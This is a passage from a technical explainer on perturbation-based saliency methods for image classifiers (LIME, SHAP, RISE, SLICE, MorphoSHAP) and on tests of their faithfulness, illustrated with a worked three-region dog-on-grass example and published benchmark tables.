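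Here D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. To keep the explanation short, LIME first picks at most K superpixels with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero. It then refits the formula using only those superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues used K = 10 for their guitar photograph.

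Three regions give eight combinations, so we can fit the formula to all of them. With equal weights, the coefficients are 0.53 for the head, 0.23 for the body and 0.13 for the grass, and the constant φ_0 is −0.03. The formula predicts 0.86 for the full photograph, where the classifier gives 0.92. It cannot be exact because the grass raises the score only when the head is visible, and a linear formula cannot represent that dependence. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly non-linear model may have no faithful linear explanation, and suggest reporting how well the formula fits.

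LIME's results can be close to those of gradient methods. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) derives the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of samples grows. For smooth models, these values resemble integrated gradients summed over each superpixel.

### Shapley values

Shapley values, which Cai applied to the cells of a feature map, can also divide the score among image regions. For n regions and a score v(S) when only the set S is visible, the value of region i is its average effect over all orders of adding the regions:

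φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out region i, and |S| is the number of regions in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i.

The next table gives the effect of adding each region in the example, with the weights that three methods give to these effects.

| Already visible | Head adds | Body adds | Grass adds | Weight in occlusion | Weight in equal-weight linear fit | Weight in Shapley value |
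|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Head | – | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Body | 0.30 | – | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Grass | 0.70 | 0.30 | – | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Both other regions | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The Shapley value for the grass is 0/3 + 0.20/6 + 0/6 + 0.32/3 = 0.14. The head gets 0.54 and the body 0.24, and the three values add up to 0.92.

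All three methods average the same measured effects, so they disagree only because they weight those effects differently. Occlusion counts only a region's effect when everything else is visible, which is when the grass matters most. The other two methods also count cases where the grass adds little or nothing. Occlusion is still correct on a narrower question, since removing the grass from this photograph does lower the score more than removing the body.

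Lundberg and Lee justify Shapley values by three properties:

- Local accuracy: the values, together with the score for an empty image, add up to the model's score for the full image.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the original input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a region's effect grows or stays the same in every combination, the region's value does not fall.

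Among methods that explain a score as a sum of one value per region, only Shapley values have all three properties. In the example, occlusion and the equal-weight fit both lack local accuracy: their values total 1.16 and 0.89. *Shap-CAM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent list, which includes the requirement that two regions with identical roles get identical values. These properties determine how to divide the score once someone has chosen the regions and the baseline, but they do not help with either choice.

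The regions with the highest Shapley values also aren't necessarily the best group to keep. The head and body have the two highest values but score 0.60 together, while the head and grass score 0.70. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) points out that regions with high values may carry overlapping information.

The main obstacle is that an exact calculation needs the score of every combination of regions, which takes about 10¹⁵ runs for 50 superpixels. Zheng and colleagues instead sample random orders of the regions. In the example, the order grass, head, body gives contributions of 0, 0.70 and 0.22. For n regions, one order takes about n runs and gives one estimate per region. Averaging over many orders brings the estimates closer to the true values.

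### KernelSHAP: Shapley values from a weighted fit

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates Shapley values by fitting the same linear formula as LIME. It drops LIME's limit on the number of superpixels and replaces the distance weights with:

π(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

Here k is the number of visible regions and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k regions from n. The weight is infinite when no regions or all regions are visible, so the formula must match the model exactly in those two cases.

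With three regions, each region alone and each pair has a weight of 1/3. The coefficients must add up to 0.92, so the score of a pair also gives a target for the region left out. For example, the head and body together score 0.60, which leaves 0.32 for the grass. Each coefficient therefore has two targets, the region's score alone and its occlusion score. The midpoints of these targets are 0.56 for the head, 0.26 for the body and 0.16 for the grass. They add up to 0.98, so the fit subtracts 0.02 from each to give the Shapley values of 0.54, 0.24 and 0.14.

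With more regions, KernelSHAP's weights differ sharply from LIME's. For 50 regions, an image with one visible region has a weight of 0.02, as does an image with one hidden region, while an image with 25 visible regions has a weight of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. KernelSHAP therefore favours nearly empty images as much as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME favours only nearly complete images. A program can apply KernelSHAP's weights in the fit or draw combinations of regions in proportion to them, and *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that the two methods are equivalent.

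The regression also gives more accurate estimates than sampling orders does when the number of runs is limited. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared the regression with sampling orders on two decision trees, one with 10 features and one that used only 3 of its 100 features. The regression's estimates were much more accurate on both.

### RISE: averaging random masks

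RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) needs neither superpixels nor a fitted formula. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define a pixel's importance as the average target score over random masks that leave the pixel visible. With N masks M_m, the estimate for pixel p is:

R(p) = 1/(N · E[M]) · Σ_m f(I ⊙ M_m) · M_m(p)

Here I ⊙ M_m is the image multiplied by the mask, and E[M] is the average mask value.

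Each RISE mask starts as a 7 by 7 grid in which every cell is 1 or 0 with equal probability. RISE enlarges the grid by interpolation until it is slightly larger than the image, then cuts out an image-sized piece at a random offset. Interpolation makes the dimming vary gradually across the image, which avoids sharp edges that could distort the classifier's output. The random offset varies where the cell boundaries fall.

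In the three-region example, if we ignore the smoothing, RISE gives 0.68 to the head, 0.53 to the body and 0.48 to the grass. This is the same order as in the equal-weight fit, but a region that never changed the score would get 0.415, the average score over all eight combinations, instead of zero. RISE values are therefore useful for comparing regions within one image, but they do not divide the score among the regions.

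Petsiuk and colleagues tested the maps on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, using insertion scores (higher is better) and deletion scores (lower is better).

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.727 | 0.108 |
| LIME | 0.694 | 0.122 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.677 | 0.123 |
| Sliding-square occlusion | 0.662 | 0.142 |

RISE came first on both, but it ran the classifier on 8,000 masked copies of each image, compared with 1,000 for LIME and 441 for the sliding square. The comparison therefore does not show which method is best for a fixed amount of computation. Even with 8,000 masks, some RISE maps had noisy backgrounds, especially when the objects varied in size.

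The maps can still help explain a specific mistake. When a ResNet-50 predicted "cow" for a photograph of several sheep, the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that black sheep may have been scarce in the training data. D-RISE later adapted the method to object detectors.

### Kernel width and the number of samples

LIME's kernel width, σ, can change the ranking of regions. The three-region example shows this if D² is the number of hidden regions. With σ = 1, an image with one hidden region gets 2.7 times the weight of an image with two, and the body ranks just above the grass. With σ = 0.9, the ratio is 3.4 and the grass ranks above the body. The order changes at a ratio of 3. As σ shrinks further, LIME's coefficients approach the occlusion scores.

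A narrow kernel also wastes samples. When σ is 1, a copy with half of its 50 superpixels hidden has a weight of exp(−25), or about 10⁻¹¹. The map may then depend on the few copies that happen to be close to the original.

Later tests showed that LIME can be sensitive to sampling noise, although Ribeiro and colleagues had expected the weights to make it fairly robust. *GLIME* (2023) shows two LIME maps of the same image, each made with 16,384 samples, that differ noticeably only because the random seed changed. The linear formula explained almost none of the variation in the model's scores. As a remedy, *GLIME* proposes letting users choose the distribution of samples, including distributions concentrated near the original image.

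Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (*Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, 2024) trace some failures to the narrow range of scores that random masks can produce. If each of 50 superpixels has an even chance of being hidden, about 97% of the copies will have between 18 and 32 hidden. A classifier may give nearly all of these copies a low score, which leaves little variation for the formula to fit. Rashid and colleagues report that the coefficients are then sometimes tiny and almost uniform, so the map highlights no region. They instead sample separately from different groups of masks and adjust the weights to avoid bias.

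Taking more samples reduces only the uncertainty that comes from random sampling. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also examines how LIME's settings affect its explanations and how their trustworthiness varies between inputs. *S-LIME* (2021) uses a statistical test to decide when there are enough samples for a repeatable result, but a repeatable map can still depend on an arbitrary kernel width.

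### SLICE and the search for repeatable maps

*SLICE* (Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, 2024) examined how LIME maps change from run to run. In one example, the Inception v3 classifier identified an Egyptian cat with a probability of 0.45. LIME ranked some superpixels among the five strongest pieces of evidence for "Egyptian cat" in one run but counted them as evidence against it in another.

Bora and colleagues attribute part of the problem to LIME's masking. Setting whole superpixels to zero produces images far from the original, and the classifier's scores for them fluctuate widely. SLICE makes two changes:

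- It blurs superpixels instead of blacking them out. For each image and model, it tries several blur strengths and keeps the one at which a linear formula fits the scores best.
- It removes superpixels whose sign is unstable. It refits the formula on up to 10,000 random resamples of the data, drops every superpixel whose coefficient changes sign, and repeats the process until the remaining signs are stable or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

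*SLICE* tests its method on 50 images from each of two datasets, with two classifiers and 20 runs per image. Its consistency measure runs from 0 to 1 and combines agreement on signs with agreement on ranks. The supplement reports median gains over LIME of 0.60 to 0.76, depending on the dataset and classifier. Most of the improvement came from the blur. Leaving it out lowered the median by 0.51 to 0.56, while keeping the unstable superpixels lowered it by only 0.01 to 0.22.

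The evidence that SLICE's maps are also more faithful is weaker. Median improvements over LIME in insertion and deletion scores were statistically significant but very small, between 0.002 and 0.01. SLICE took 89 seconds per image on Inception v3, compared with 19 for LIME.

Bandyopadhyay, Bindra and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of 'SLICE'*, repeated the tests and added a third dataset. They confirmed that SLICE is more consistent than LIME but disputed that it is more faithful, partly because LIME's maps often overlapped better with the true outlines of objects. Such overlap is doubtful evidence of faithfulness, since a classifier may rely on the background. They also proposed GRID-LIME, which replaces superpixels with a regular grid, improves stability and stays computationally efficient.

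### Masked images are unlike training images

All these methods use the score of a masked image to infer how the model uses the remaining content. But a change in the score may reflect the mask as well as the missing content, because classifiers are trained on complete photographs, and a dog with grey patches over half its body is unlike anything in most training sets. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues describe how restoring an oval piece of an image on a plain background could lead a classifier to predict "balloon".

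Blurring produces less artificial images, but it may not hide enough. Petsiuk and colleagues found that a good classifier can often fill in the details of a small blurred region from its surroundings. The score then barely changes, so an important region can look unimportant. They therefore replaced pixels with a constant colour in the deletion test and started the insertion test from a blurred image.

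Another approach is to fill the gap with realistic content from a generative model, which *S-LIME* mentions as a way to make LIME harder to fool. A model that can recognize masked images could behave well on them and differently on real ones, and realistic content makes masked images harder to recognize. However, the generator might replace a dog's masked head with another dog's head, which would leave the evidence in the image.

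Vision transformers can process an image without filling in its hidden patches. Sumiyasu and colleagues exclude these patches from the attention step, noting that a fill colour can introduce new features and change the Shapley values. Excluding patches avoids this problem, but an incomplete set may still be unfamiliar to a network trained on whole images.

### Changing the regions: MorphoSHAP

How a program divides the image can matter as much as how it calculates the scores. In the example, if a segmentation algorithm joins the dog's head to the grass, the combined region has a Shapley value of 0.66 and the body has 0.26. The map then colours the grass as strongly as the head, although the grass got only 0.14 as a separate region. *DSEG-LIME* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) argues that poor segmentation makes the explanations LIME produces less consistent, and replaces LIME's superpixels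 with a hierarchy of segments from a data-driven method.

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) keeps KernelSHAP's calculation but replaces superpixels with shapes. The method finds connected dark and bright areas at different brightness levels and fills the holes inside them. This produces a hierarchy in which any two shapes are either separate or nested, as the marks on a clock are nested inside its face. To limit duplication, the method discards a shape if more than half of it overlaps shapes already kept.

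KernelSHAP then covers up to 1,024 combinations of shapes with mid-grey and estimates a value for each shape. A pixel's score in the map is the sum of the values of all the shapes that contain it. The program also labels each shape by size and geometry, so it can report that a large elongated structure and a small circular one supported the prediction. The labels can be wrong. On 493 photographs of traffic signs, the program found and correctly named the sign's shape in 74%.

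Prabhakaran and colleagues compared the methods on five datasets with three networks: a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt. The ImageNet results, averaged over the networks, were:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.685 | 0.253 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.435 | 0.144 | 1.64 |
| KernelSHAP with superpixels | 0.736 | 0.223 | 0.82 |
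| KernelSHAP with regions from a brightness threshold | 0.553 | 0.406 | not given |
| ShapBPT, with a tree of image regions | 0.792 | 0.175 | 0.29 |
| MorphoSHAP | 0.876 | 0.126 | 0.13 |

The two KernelSHAP rows differ only in the regions they use, but their insertion scores are 0.18 apart. MorphoSHAP had the best insertion score on four of the five datasets and the best deletion score on three. On galaxy images, ShapBPT had a better deletion score than MorphoSHAP (0.074 compared with 0.116).

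The comparison may favour MorphoSHAP because the tests add and remove whole shapes for it but use other units for the other methods. A single shape can cover more than half the image, so the first step may restore most of the evidence. The method leaves any area outside the selected shapes visible throughout its calculation, so that area never gets a value. MorphoSHAP may be fast because many images have only a few shapes. In a separate test, its scores stopped improving at 256 samples, the number of possible combinations of eight shapes.

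MorphoSHAP's scores also depended on the baseline. Across ImageNet and satellite images, its insertion score was 0.875 with mid-grey, 0.839 with white, 0.822 with blur and 0.786 with black. But white had a better deletion score than grey (0.186 against 0.244), so neither was clearly best. Because the baseline affects both the map and the test, these scores don't measure how much the maps themselves changed.

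In one study, 43 participants saw only the part of an image that a method ranked highest, with the visible area equal across methods. They identified the object 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP, 91.7% with Grad-CAM and 85.6% with ShapBPT. When they compared the full maps, they chose MorphoSHAP as the clearest in 60% of trials. These results suggest that shapes are easy to read, but people could prefer a map that misrepresents the model. Prabhakaran and colleagues expect MorphoSHAP to work less well when a prediction depends on fine texture, which has no clear outline to extract.

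## Checking whether a map reflects the model

How plausible a map looks is not a reliable sign of whether it reflects the model. Most tests therefore change the model, the image or the training data, and check whether the resulting map is what a faithful method would produce. Randomizing the model's weights is one of the easiest tests to run and can quickly expose a method that ignores the model.

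### Randomizing the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests. The first destroys what the network has learned:

1. Make a map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random values and make the map again.
3. Continue downwards until the whole network is random, comparing each new map with the first.

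One test is to replace the network's learned weights with random ones and compute the map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the network learned. An edge detector would fail this test because it traces the outline of a bird without using the network.

The second test is to train a new network on the same images with shuffled labels. The networks Adebayo and colleagues trained this way memorized the shuffled labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training images but only chance accuracy on new ones. If a map depends on the link between images and labels, it should differ sharply between a network trained on shuffled labels and one trained on the correct labels.

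Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the tests, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. The maps from the two failing methods barely changed when the network's weights were random. Yet in Selvaraju and colleagues' studies, Guided Grad-CAM had helped online workers recognize classes and identify the more accurate network. A map that helps people therefore doesn't necessarily depend on the network's weights.

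After several blocks of the network had random weights, the integrated gradients map still showed the shape of a bird, but the signs of the attributions had changed. The rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero when signs were included and stayed high for absolute values. The shape remains because integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the image's own contrast shows in the map. LIME maps need similar care because the superpixel outlines come from the image and stay the same whatever the weights.

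The choice of similarity measure can also determine whether a map passes the test. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a vision transformer that produces its own maps. After full randomization, the maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, where 1 means an identical pattern. But the highest-scoring tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity tends to be high for any two smooth maps without negative values. RISE maps also kept a near-perfect cosine similarity even though their ranks and top patches agreed less.

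### Disputes over the randomization test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some failures come from the images. Each picture in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains one digit and nothing else. A random network may therefore respond to the digit, and the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit too. The two maps can then be similar even if the method works properly.

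To separate these explanations, Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits. They trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit, each with 99% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and both maps differed from a random network's. Guided Backpropagation also passed a test with a network trained on pairs of ImageNet pictures, where only one picture in each pair determined the label. The evidence is mostly example maps, but it shows that Guided Backpropagation's maps can depend on what a network has learned.

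Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further objections. First, a method that outputs pure noise gets an excellent score, because its maps before and after randomization are not similar. The test therefore favours speckled maps such as plain gradients. Second, randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower layers intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake cannot affect the output, whatever the upper weights are. A faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomization, so some similarity is correct.

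Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation matched the effects of occlusion much better than plain gradients or integrated gradients, although it does worse on the randomization test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) retested the original result and found that every method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights, which supported part of that result.

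The objections are strong reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. The test is still useful for one's own model and images, where an unchanged map is a reason to look for a cause. Passing proves little because a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative for the task at hand, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes.

Different calculations can also produce similar maps. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the paths along which a method passes relevance back through a network, rather than the finished maps. This separated trained networks from randomized ones even when their maps looked alike.

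### Insertion and deletion

The next step is to check whether the highlighted regions affect the output, using the insertion and deletion scores from the earlier comparisons. Insertion adds pixels to a blurred or blank image, and deletion removes them from the full image, both starting with the map's highest-scoring pixels. Each test records the target score after every step, and the area under the resulting curve should be high for insertion and low for deletion.

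The two tests can disagree even in a tiny example. For the invented photograph of a dog on a lawn, Shapley values ranked the regions as head, body, grass, while occlusion ranked them as head, grass, body. Joining the measured scores with straight lines gives these areas:

| Order | Target score during insertion | Insertion | Target score during deletion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body, grass | 0, 0.50, 0.60, 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.92, 0.30, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
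| Head, grass, body | 0, 0.50, 0.70, 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.92, 0.30, 0.30, 0 | 0.35 |

The order from occlusion scores better on insertion, because the grass adds more to the score than the body does once the head is visible, while the order from Shapley values scores better on deletion, because the body is the only evidence left once the head is gone. The two tests measure a region's effect with different other regions visible, so neither can show which map is right.

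Both tests use only the order of the pixels, so they cannot show whether one region matters twice as much as another. They also follow a single class, and Elisha and colleagues point out that a good score doesn't show whether a map distinguishes that class from a similar one, such as a husky from a shih-tzu. Masked images are also unlike training images, so the score may partly reflect the masking.

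Some related measures can give good scores to meaningless maps. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) tested one such map, with a value of 0.5 at every pixel except two. On 1,000 ImageNet images, it scored about as well as real methods on Average Drop, the fall in probability when only the highlighted region stays visible. It also did well on ADCC, which combines Average Drop with compactness and consistency. Cai used measures of this kind to compare CAM methods, so small differences in those results deserve little weight.

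ROAD (Remove and Debias) was better at detecting the meaningless maps. It removes the pixels ranked most relevant from one copy of the image and those ranked least relevant from another, then fills the gaps by blending them with their surroundings. The score is the difference in the target probability between the two copies, averaged over several amounts of removal. The meaningless maps got low scores because their pixel rankings had no relation to the prediction.

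### How results change with the architecture

In 2026, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, compared 11 methods on a ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-Base, and the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. They used ImageNet and ten medical datasets, and scored maps only for correctly classified images. The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* gives these average scores for a sample of 5,000 ImageNet validation images:

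| Method | ResNet-50: insertion, deletion | ViT-Base: insertion, deletion | CLIP: insertion, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.630, 0.165 | 0.525, 0.138 | 0.384, 0.248 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564, 0.083 | 0.406, 0.142 | 0.360, 0.067 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.320, 0.055 | 0.404, 0.143 | 0.298, 0.068 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.501, 0.058 | 0.493, 0.150 | 0.397, 0.068 |
| Occlusion | 0.248, 0.073 | 0.354, 0.192 | 0.289, 0.145 |
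| Integrated gradients along random directions | 0.149, 0.082 | 0.240, 0.169 | 0.165, 0.106 |

On the ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scores far better than integrated gradients on insertion but far worse on deletion. Kowsar and colleagues attribute such differences to Grad-CAM's coarse maps, which restore the model's confidence quickly but include irrelevant areas. Insertion may also favour smooth maps because they restore whole connected patches.

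The last row suggests another reason for the split. Random directions, which Kowsar and colleagues included as a lower bound, had the worst insertion score on all three networks. Yet on the ResNet-50 their deletion score was half that of Grad-CAM, and lower is better. Removing scattered pixels may disrupt recognition wherever they are, so a low deletion score alone is weak evidence that a map highlights the right pixels.

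The pattern also depends on the network. On ViT-Base, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients have almost the same deletion score. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients have identical insertion and deletion scores on both transformers, presumably because these networks contain no ReLU steps for Guided Backpropagation to modify.

Results from photographs did not carry over reliably to medical images. On one set of CT images with a ResNet-50, integrated gradients beat Grad-CAM on both insertion (0.533 against 0.316) and deletion (0.193 against 0.216).

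Kowsar and colleagues also ranked the methods by their average performance on six measures across all datasets. SmoothGrad came first on the ResNet-50 but 11th on ViT-Base. Grad-CAM came fourth on the ResNet-50, first on ViT-Base and second on CLIP, behind occlusion.

The exact ranks are less dependable than the scores. For Grad-CAM on the ResNet-50 and ImageNet, the main paper lists an average rank of 2.67 and the supplement lists 4.50. In the ImageNet results, two of the six measures have the same value as each other for each method, so the average effectively counts one measure twice. On two of the medical datasets, the ResNet-50 assigned nearly every test image to one class. But the raw ImageNet scores alone show that a method's results on one architecture may not hold on another.

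The six measures included sensitivity, which is how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. On the ResNet-50, adding SmoothGrad to integrated gradients reduced sensitivity from 0.350 to 0.196. SmoothGrad applied to plain gradients had the highest sensitivity, at 0.773. Stability is useful but not sufficient, since a map that never changed would be perfectly stable without explaining anything.

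### Retraining after removal

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2019, addresses the problem of unfamiliar masked images by training a new network on them:

1. Make a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in each image with a uniform colour.
3. Train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy.
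4. Repeat with randomly chosen pixels for comparison.

Removing the pixels that a good method ranks as most important should lower accuracy more than removing random pixels does. Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods did no better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps from many noisy copies of an image, were among the exceptions.

However, the retrained network may use different evidence from the original. If the original recognized dogs by their heads, a map highlighting heads would be correct, but a network retrained on headless dogs could learn to use tails. Its accuracy would stay high, so the map would look poor. ROAR is therefore better at finding information in a dataset than at explaining one trained network. It also requires many training runs.

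The mask can also reveal the answer. If a map follows the outline of a bird, the blank area is bird-shaped, and the new network can learn to recognize that shape. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, measured this leak on 21 artificial datasets whose labels follow logical rules. The data are short sequences of values instead of images, so one can calculate exactly what the remaining inputs reveal.

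Retrained networks did better than the inputs left unmasked could logically justify, by an average of 22 percentage points for masks from integrated gradients and 52 for masks from Grad-CAM. Allowing for sensible guesses about the hidden values reduced these gaps to 14 and 21 points. The networks must have gained the rest from another source, such as the positions of the masks.

### Pointing games and human expectation

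The pointing game checks whether a map marks the object that a person would point to. It counts a hit when the map's highest-scoring pixel falls inside the annotated object, and the result is the share of hits:

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

This ignores everything except one pixel. The energy-based version uses the whole map, and divides the sum of the scores inside the object's box by the sum over the image:

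energy inside = Σ_(pixels in box) M(p) / Σ_(all pixels) M(p)

If a map's scores add up to 100 and those inside the object's box add up to 60, the result is 0.6. But a uniform map would also get 0.6 if the box covered 60% of the image, so the result depends partly on the object's size.

Both versions measure agreement with an annotation, so they measure faithfulness only if the model uses the annotated object. Domeniconi and colleagues give the example of a tumour classifier trained on X-rays in which every positive image has a small cross at the bottom. The network learns to detect the cross, and a faithful map highlights it. A doctor might call that a bad map, and a pointing game based on the tumour would count a miss, even though the map reveals a serious fault in the classifier.

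Conversely, a map that does not depend on the model can score well in a pointing game by highlighting prominent objects, because photographs in many datasets show one large object near the centre. Pointing games are more informative when there is independent evidence of what the model uses.

### Planted cues with a known answer

Researchers can create that evidence by building a dataset in which only one part of each image predicts the label. Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on detailed backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same distribution of backgrounds, so the background could not help a classifier. The networks reached about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds, so they must have used the shapes.

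The team made maps with ten methods on four networks and compared them with the true positions of the shapes. They then checked which automatic measures agreed best with these results. Average Drop had the weakest correlation, both on the shapes and on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts. A new measure, ARCC, replaces Average Drop with ROAD in the combined ADCC score. ARCC did best on the shapes and about as well as ROAD on FunnyBirds.

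Even here, the exact pixels the network relies on are unknown. It might recognize a triangle from one corner, and a map of that corner would then be faithful but match the full outline poorly.

Users can plant a cue in their own data, such as a small mark added to the training images of one class. They should first confirm that the trained network relies on the mark by adding it to images of other classes and seeing whether the prediction changes. If the prediction changes, a map that misses the mark has failed the test, but a map that highlights it has passed only for compact cues.

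### What theory rules out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

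Two models can give a pixel the same attribution but respond in opposite ways when it changes. Suppose a score depends on the brightness of one pixel, which is 0 in the baseline and 0.8 in the image. In model A, the score is half the brightness, so it is 0.4 for the image. In model B, the score equals the brightness up to 0.6, then falls at the same rate, so it is also 0.4. A complete and linear method gives the pixel an attribution of 0.4 in both models. But brightening the pixel to 0.9 raises A's score to 0.45 and lowers B's to 0.3.

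The theorem generalizes this example. It concerns a user who wants to infer from the attribution how the model responds to small changes in a feature. If the class of possible models is rich enough, any rule for doing this satisfies:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Here sensitivity is the worst-case probability of detecting a behaviour in models that have it, and specificity is the worst-case probability of correctly ruling it out in models that don't. The two also add up to 1 for a coin flip. The theorem requires a baseline that extends beyond the small range being studied, and a model class that can represent simple piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks can.

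Real networks might be more predictable than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of three image datasets and tested whether attributions could be used to tell which way a pixel affected the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing, as did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover. Those last three methods did much better than chance on some simpler tabular datasets.

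Some maps can still be useful despite this result. In the example, either score would fall by exactly 0.4 if the pixel were set to its baseline value, so the attribution correctly describes the effect of removing the pixel. It is misleading when used to predict the effect of a small change. The experiments also tested single pixels, while most users care about larger regions.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs changed to test it. For a ten-pixel example, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would find over 90% of real dependences without false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. Testing a few realistic edits, such as removing a watermark, takes far fewer runs but gives no such guarantee.

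*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose wheels and windows always appear together, and one network relies on wheels while an equally accurate one relies on windows. A faithful ranking puts wheels first for the first network and windows first for the second. A stable ranking must be the same for both networks, and a complete ranking cannot leave wheels and windows tied. A faithful method's maps may therefore change after retraining, even if accuracy stays the same.

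Schwenke and Atzmueller also use their datasets to test whether one score per input is enough to express how inputs combine. Their rules use AND (every input must be on), OR (at least one must be on) and XOR (exactly one must be on). XOR shows the difficulty best. If a classifier gives a score of 1 when exactly one of two marks is visible and 0 otherwise, a picture with both marks has a score of 0. Each mark raises the score by 1 if added first and lowers it by 1 if added second, so both Shapley values are zero. The map is therefore blank, even though removing either mark would change the score from 0 to 1.

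The study compared 14 methods that give one score per input, using small convolutional networks and transformers that had learned the rules perfectly. Some inputs never affected the label, and a good map should rank these below the inputs needed for the answer. Integrated gradients did best on this measure, but still ranked at least one needed input below an irrelevant one in 26% of cases, averaged over the classes, compared with 45% for KernelSHAP and 46% for Grad-CAM. XOR rules were generally the hardest.

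Schwenke and Atzmueller think XOR relations are rare in photographs, since a photograph that shows a dog can also show a cat. They expect image classes to depend mostly on combinations of AND and OR, which may explain why maps often work reasonably well in practice.

### Do maps help people?

A faithful map may still be of little use to the person looking at it. Controlled studies test usefulness by asking participants to judge whether a prediction is correct or to predict what the model will do.

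In *HIVE*, published in 2022, Kim, Meister and colleagues tested four kinds of visual explanation, including Grad-CAM, with nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations increased trust even when the model was wrong, and people could not reliably use them to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. For example, a map that highlights a bird's head can look equally reasonable whether or not the network has named the right species.

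*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether maps teach people how a classifier behaves. The 1,150 participants studied examples of a classifier's predictions, with or without maps, and then predicted its output for new images. Maps helped with a classifier that relied on the background to tell huskies from wolves, but none of the methods tested helped people understand a classifier's errors on ImageNet.

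Defenders of attribution maps can cite the first of these results and the two earlier cases in which maps helped people notice that a classifier relied on snow or gender. In all three, the model used a visible feature in the wrong place, and people could name the feature once they saw where to look. Errors between similar classes are harder to diagnose with a map because the network may use the right part of the object and still misclassify it. Elisha and colleagues' distinction between questions suggests one remedy, which is to show what separates the predicted class from the correct one instead of mapping the predicted class alone.

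## Explaining one class when the image contains several objects

A classifier that labels whole images produces one score per class, however many objects the image contains. This causes difficulties when the image contains a dog and a cat, which have separate classes, when a single animal produces high scores for both "Labrador" and "ridgeback", or when the image contains two dogs, which share one class and therefore one score.

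### Logits and probabilities

Suppose a classifier has only two classes, "dog" and "cat", and gives each a logit of 2 for a photograph containing one of each animal. The softmax turns these logits into a probability of 0.50 for each class. Covering the cat lowers the cat logit to 0 and leaves the dog logit at 2, but the dog probability rises to exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)) = 0.88. If the target is the dog probability, occlusion gives the cat a score of 0.50 − 0.88 = −0.38, which marks it as evidence against the dog. If the target is the dog logit, the cat's score is 0.

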